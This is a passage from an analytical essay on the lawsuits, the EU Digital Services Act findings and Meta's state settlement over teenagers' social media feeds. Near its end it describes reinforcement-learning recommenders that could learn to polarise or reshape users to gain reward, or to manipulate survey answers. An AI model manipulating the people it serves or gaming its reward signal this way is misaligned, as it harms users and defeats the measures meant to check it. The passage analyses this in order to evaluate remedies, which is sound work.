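A claim that the company shouldn't rank a child's feed by watch time is harder to classify as a challenge to design or to publishing. Engineers could change the formula without looking at any posts, but the Ninth Circuit's precedents treat choosing which posts to recommend as publishing. Rabbit holes may therefore be the hardest of the alleged harms to present as a design defect in that court.

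Even a claim that avoids Section 230 might fail under ordinary product law. Nelson doubts that Facebook is a "product", because the term traditionally means a physical object that someone sells. The Los Angeles jury treated Instagram and YouTube as defective products, and the appeals may decide whether the law allowed that.

### What a verdict proves about causation

A civil jury decides whether a claim about particular people is more likely true than not. The Los Angeles jury found that Kaley's use of the apps was a substantial factor in her difficulties, which does not rule out other causes, including abuse at home. The 70–30 split divides responsibility between the two companies but doesn't measure how much of her depression came from each app.

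The verdict is also weak evidence about which feature harmed the plaintiff. Her lawyers presented infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters together, and nobody can test what would have happened to her if one of them had been absent.

General studies can't settle an individual case either. In the Melbourne study, about 28 in 100 heavier users had high depressive symptoms. Even if social media caused the whole difference from lighter users, it would account for only about 6 of those 28 cases, or roughly one in five. A lawyer who could show only that her client was a depressed heavy user would fall well short of the "more likely than not" standard. The lawyer would need evidence about the client, such as when the symptoms began and whether they eased when the client stopped using the app.

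A jury that has such evidence could therefore be right about Kaley even if social media does little harm to most teenagers. A verdict for the companies would not have shown that their apps are safe. The plaintiffs whose cases reach a verdict aren't a representative sample of users, because courts select the test cases and companies settle some of them.

The Los Angeles verdict gives the incentive explanation some support, because jurors accepted, after hearing both sides, that the companies built their apps to be addictive and knew of the danger. It hardly tests the agency explanation, because the jury didn't have to decide whether either recommender had learned a strategy that nobody specified. The jury could have reached the same verdict about an endless chronological feed with repeated notifications.

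## What regulators and settlements try to change

A jury can make a company pay for a past injury, but regulators and settlements can also change the app that teenagers will use. The choice of what to change usually reflects a belief about what causes the harm. The table sorts the main remedies by what they act on.

| Acts on | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Minimum age of 16 | Use harms children, for whatever reason |
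| Time and interface features | Night block, no infinite scroll | Mostly the incentive explanation: companies add features that prolong use |
| Personalisation | Chronological feed for teenagers | Either explanation: choosing posts by behaviour does harm |
| Ranking objective | No credit for viewing time | The incentive explanation: companies reward the wrong behaviour |
| Ability to plan | Shorter horizon, penalties on preference shifts | The agency explanation |
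| Revenue or liability | Fines, damages, settlements | The incentive explanation: companies respond to costs |

### Age limits

Since December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This is not a count of children who stopped using the platforms, because one child can have several accounts, and a child who loses one may open another with a false birth date or watch without logging in. It also doesn't measure changes in sleep or depression.

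Measuring those effects is harder than counting accounts. Researchers could compare Australians just under 16 with those just over 16, since the two groups are otherwise much alike. But if Haidt is right that social media harms whole groups of friends, the law may also help 16-year-olds whose younger friends have left, and the comparison would then understate its benefit. Comparing Australia with another country would avoid that problem, but anything else that changed in only one of the countries would distort the result.

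Even if Australia's ban clearly helped children, that wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a child without an account loses the ranking, the endless scroll and the notifications all at once. Other governments are following Australia anyway. In February 2026, Spain's prime minister announced a law against social media for under-16s, as Europe.Table's *TikTok* (2026) reports.

### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

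The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the requirement. In 2026 the Commission made three preliminary findings about addictive design or harmful recommendations, two against TikTok and one against Meta.

On 6 February the European Commission found that TikTok's design probably broke the law. It argued that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" people with new videos, which can push them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission considered TikTok's existing screen-time tools "easy to dismiss". The Commission also said that parental controls require time and skill from parents.

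The European Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means.

The Commission drew on TikTok's internal documents, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Its complaint that users can dismiss the tools is consistent with the trials in which people ignored weak interruptions to their scrolling. We don't yet know whether a feed that ends would improve a teenager's mental health, so the case for removing infinite scroll rests more on how it prolongs use than on any measured benefit of removing it.

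The finding against Instagram and Facebook followed on 10 July and also concerned infinite scroll and autoplay. *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026) reports the Commission's view that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including children's. Meta denied similar allegations in the American states' lawsuit.

Some supporters of these cases directly blame business incentives. Alexandra Geese, a member of the European Parliament quoted by Foo (2026), said that many platforms exploit addictive mechanisms "to boost advertising revenue" at the expense of children's health. But the Commission only has to show that the company failed to assess a risk properly or to reduce it, not that it had a particular motive.

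All three findings are preliminary. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply, and the Commission can impose a fine only after a final decision. The fine can be up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024, and Cecilia Isola, a researcher at an Italian foundation, told Stokel-Walker that in earlier cases the process after such findings had taken a year or more.

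### The "For You" feed

The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November concerns TikTok's recommender itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* alleges that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) adds details from the Commission's press release and reporting by The Record. Psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists helped investigators examine roughly 20,000 videos. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, from trends such as "SkinnyTok" and "what I eat in a day". Officials said such videos could do harm when shown repeatedly, even if each looked harmless on its own.

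TikTok has measures to vary what it recommends, but the Commission thinks they don't reduce repetition enough. It also thinks pressing "not interested" may not change a feed much, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something. TikTok could rank videos differently. X, for example, gives a large negative weight to the predicted chance that a user will mark a post "not interested".

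The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok answered that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how its platform works. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

The mechanism the Commission describes needs no planning, so a fixed predictor could produce it. If TikTok stopped using viewing time as a signal, that would help a girl whose only sign of interest in dieting videos was lingering on them. It would do less for a girl who also likes or searches for such videos, and nothing for one with an eating disorder who explicitly asks for them. TikTok would also have to collect enough explicit preferences to replace viewing time, but hardly anyone answers surveys.

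A separate European proposal, the KIDS Act, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. If "solely" is read literally, a company could comply by adding a survey prediction to its formula with so little weight that the order of posts stayed the same. In the earlier two-post example, any survey weight below about 2.8 left the order unchanged.

### A duty that covers unintended harm

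A platform can break either of two DSA rules on systemic risk without intending harm or hosting any illegal videos. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Article 34 requires platforms to consider whether and how the design of their recommenders influences systemic risks. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. TikTok could therefore be in breach if it failed to assess or address the risk of filling users' feeds with videos about weight loss, even if its engineers never intended that result.

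This duty also removes much of the advantage of not investigating harm to users. A company that never studied its teenage users could tell an American jury that it didn't know what was happening to them, though the jury might still find it negligent. Under Article 34, the company can be in breach for failing to study them.

In its 2025 risk report, TikTok did acknowledge the danger of "Concentrated Content", meaning permitted videos that may harm people who watch many of them. It also accepted that recommendations based on past engagement could narrow what users see. But it put Concentrated Content in a broad category with dangerous challenges and other risks, and rated the category as a whole "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

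Isola found little in the report about what TikTok recommends after someone watches a first video of this kind, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models meant to avoid showing similar videos in a row. The report doesn't specify how much repetition they allow.

TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits. If the company removed every video that broke the rules, a girl could still see forty permitted dieting videos a night, and the removal figures would not show it. A relevant measure would be how many teenagers see more than, say, ten such videos in an evening, with and without dispersion.

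The duty to assess risk also has a weakness, because the company itself does the first assessment and chooses the measures. Isola could criticise TikTok's choice only because it published its report, and outsiders still can't rerun the feed with dispersion turned off.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest American remedy so far is Meta's settlement with 47 states. In 2023, 29 states sued the company, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children, hiding the dangers and collecting data from children under 13. Meta settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of the trial in Oakland, and the settlement includes some states that had sued separately (Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

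The main agreement also covers the District of Columbia and three territories, and Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion under it, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, which is why some reports put the total at $18 billion. Meta will pay over ten years and admits no wrongdoing.

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the changes for users under 18. They will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta will silence notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. It will also hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a non-personalised feed.

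Techopedia's *Meta's $17 Billion Child Safety Settlement Puts a Meter on the Machine* explains that most of the app closes once a teenager reaches the time limit, but separate rules apply to messaging and long videos. Meta also has to identify under-18s reliably, because none of these limits apply to a teenager it mistakes for an adult.

The evidence supports some of these terms better than others. The night block is consistent with the London study, in which poor sleep accounted for part of the link between social media and depression, and with reports of better sleep from British families who tried an overnight curfew. The two-hour limit is close to the level of use above which the Melbourne pupils had more depressive symptoms. Hiding likes has weaker support, since Instagram's own study found only 2 percent fewer reports of negative comparison.

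An independent auditor will check whether Meta makes the changes and how well they work. The auditor can see relevant company data and interview staff, and will report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries. The audit could matter as much as the limits, because Meta has had little obligation to show outsiders whether its protections work. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that, at the trial, the states accused the head of Instagram of publicly promoting a break reminder that very few teenagers used.

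Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement within hours of the filing, and Meta's deadlines began to run the next day, according to PPC Land. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) explains that a judge reviews whether such an agreement is fair, reasonable and lawful, and whether it falls within the general scope of the dispute. Her approval therefore doesn't mean that the states had proved their case. Families and school districts can still bring their own cases, but they can't sue Meta for breaking this agreement.

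### Why some of the money depends on rivals

Meta will pay about 30 percent of the settlement money, or $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Half of that $5.3 billion depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some of the limits on Meta would also become stricter if its competitors, including Snap, accepted similar terms.

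| | Now | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payment | About 70 percent | The full amount |

Competition explains these terms. Suppose a girl spends three hours a day on Instagram and one on TikTok. When Instagram closes after two hours, she may go to bed or spend the third hour on TikTok. Meta loses an hour of her attention either way, but she benefits only if she goes to bed. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, made a similar point when he said that the framework would "only work if all our peers join us".

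The argument is sound, though Meta has an obvious interest in making it, and it is stronger for social apps than for most products. If all the main apps had a limit, a teenager who logged off at ten wouldn't miss much that her friends were doing. That would be closer to the joint exit that students in the campus experiment would have paid for.

The terms are less certain to bring in Meta's rivals, YouTube and TikTok. The states would gain $5.3 billion if the two companies joined, so they have a strong reason to press for it. Meta would pay more, but it would lose fewer teenagers to apps that allow longer use. YouTube and TikTok would have to pay and accept a one-hour limit, whereas if they stayed out they could gain some of the teenagers Instagram turns away. Their main reason to join is the risk of losing the lawsuits against them.

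This part of the settlement gives the incentive explanation some support. If protecting teenagers lost the company no money, it wouldn't need $5.3 billion of protection against its competitors. It also shows why blaming one greedy company is too simple, since an executive who wanted to shorten teenagers' visits would still have to worry about losing them to competitors.

### The feed that stays in place

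Critics object that the settlement limits how long teenagers use Instagram without changing what it does to them in that time. "The machine itself is exactly what it was," the lawyer James Rubinowitz told Techopedia. Infinite scroll remains, autoplay stays on unless someone turns it off, and the personalised feed is still the default.

EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that Meta can keep collecting the behavioural data that engagement ranking depends on. Parents can make the chronological feed the default for their child, but otherwise the teenager has to choose it. Probably few will, since hardly any users turned on Meta's earlier setting for hiding like counts.

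Meta replies that its time limits and night block "set the right path forward for our whole industry" and give parents more control. This doesn't address what a girl sees during her two permitted hours a day. At 30 seconds a video, she could watch 240 videos in that time, and if 40 percent were about dieting, she would see 96 dieting videos a day.

A better defence of the states' choice is that a two-hour limit probably cuts more from a heavy user's day than a chronological feed would. When Instagram gave adults a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by only 10 percent. Chronological feeds also contained more untrustworthy posts. The states might also have lost at trial or on appeal, or won an order that took years to enforce. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor quoted by NPR, thinks some of the changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation.

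Meta's conduct elsewhere suggests that the default matters to it. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges the rule in California's law on addictive feeds that would stop the company from giving minors a personalised feed without a parent's consent. Nine months later, Meta agreed to offer a non-personalised feed as an option. It would lose far less engagement from an optional setting that hardly anyone uses, though it might also have a principled objection to the law, since it argues that its feeds are protected speech.

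### If the other explanation were right

If regulators blame business incentives for harm that really comes from recommenders that have learned to change their users, time limits would help less than they appear to. In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a reinforcement learner needed only 30 recommendations to polarise a simulated user and gain reward from the change. A user can be shown 240 short videos in two hours, and a system rewarded for later visits can continue the next day. A time limit would reduce how much the system could show a user, but the system would still be rewarded for changing them.

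A new ranking objective might not be enough either. A reinforcement learner rewarded for survey answers could increase its reward by changing users so that they give more favourable answers. Even without such a learner, a company could remove viewing time from the formula but still use time spent in the app to choose between versions of its recommender. Repeated testing would then favour versions that prolong visits in other ways. A regulator that bans viewing time as a signal should also ask how the company decides which versions to launch.

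If regulators blamed machine agency and banned recommenders from planning ahead, but the harm came from companies ranking by watch time, a company could comply by using a fixed predictor, and the girl's feed would still fill with dieting videos. Of the remedies, this one depends most on identifying the cause correctly. It might still be worthwhile as a precaution, because Kuaishou's long-horizon system raised watch time by only about 0.1 percent, so a ban might cost companies little. Neither the changes the Commission suggested nor the settlement terms California listed include such a limit.

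The case for age limits and non-personalised feeds depends less on whether business incentives or machine agency explain the harms, because both measures keep children away from the recommender either way. They also remove its benefits, such as helping a child find videos about a hobby that none of her friends share.

Regulators can use fines and liability without knowing what causes the harm, because the company has to find the cause. A company that expects to pay for harmful feeds has a reason to change its ranking formula if watch time is the problem, and to shorten the horizon over which the system plans if planning is the problem. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called Meta's decision to settle "proof that the prospect of paying real money works" (Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026)). Investors seem to have been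 less convinced, since Meta's shares rose 2.3 percent after the announcement.

The full $17 billion, spread over ten years, equals about 31 days of Meta's 2025 revenue. The largest possible DSA fine for one decision equals about 22 days. Those sums could easily outweigh the profit from one harmful feature, but perhaps not the total profit from personalising teenagers' feeds.

Financial incentives also work only if somebody can detect the harm. A parent can check on one phone whether a night block works, but nobody can see from one phone that a recommender has changed what thousands of girls want to watch. Of the changes the Commission suggested to TikTok, regular testing is the most likely to uncover a harmful strategy that nobody had thought of, provided the tests track what happens to users as well as what they watch.
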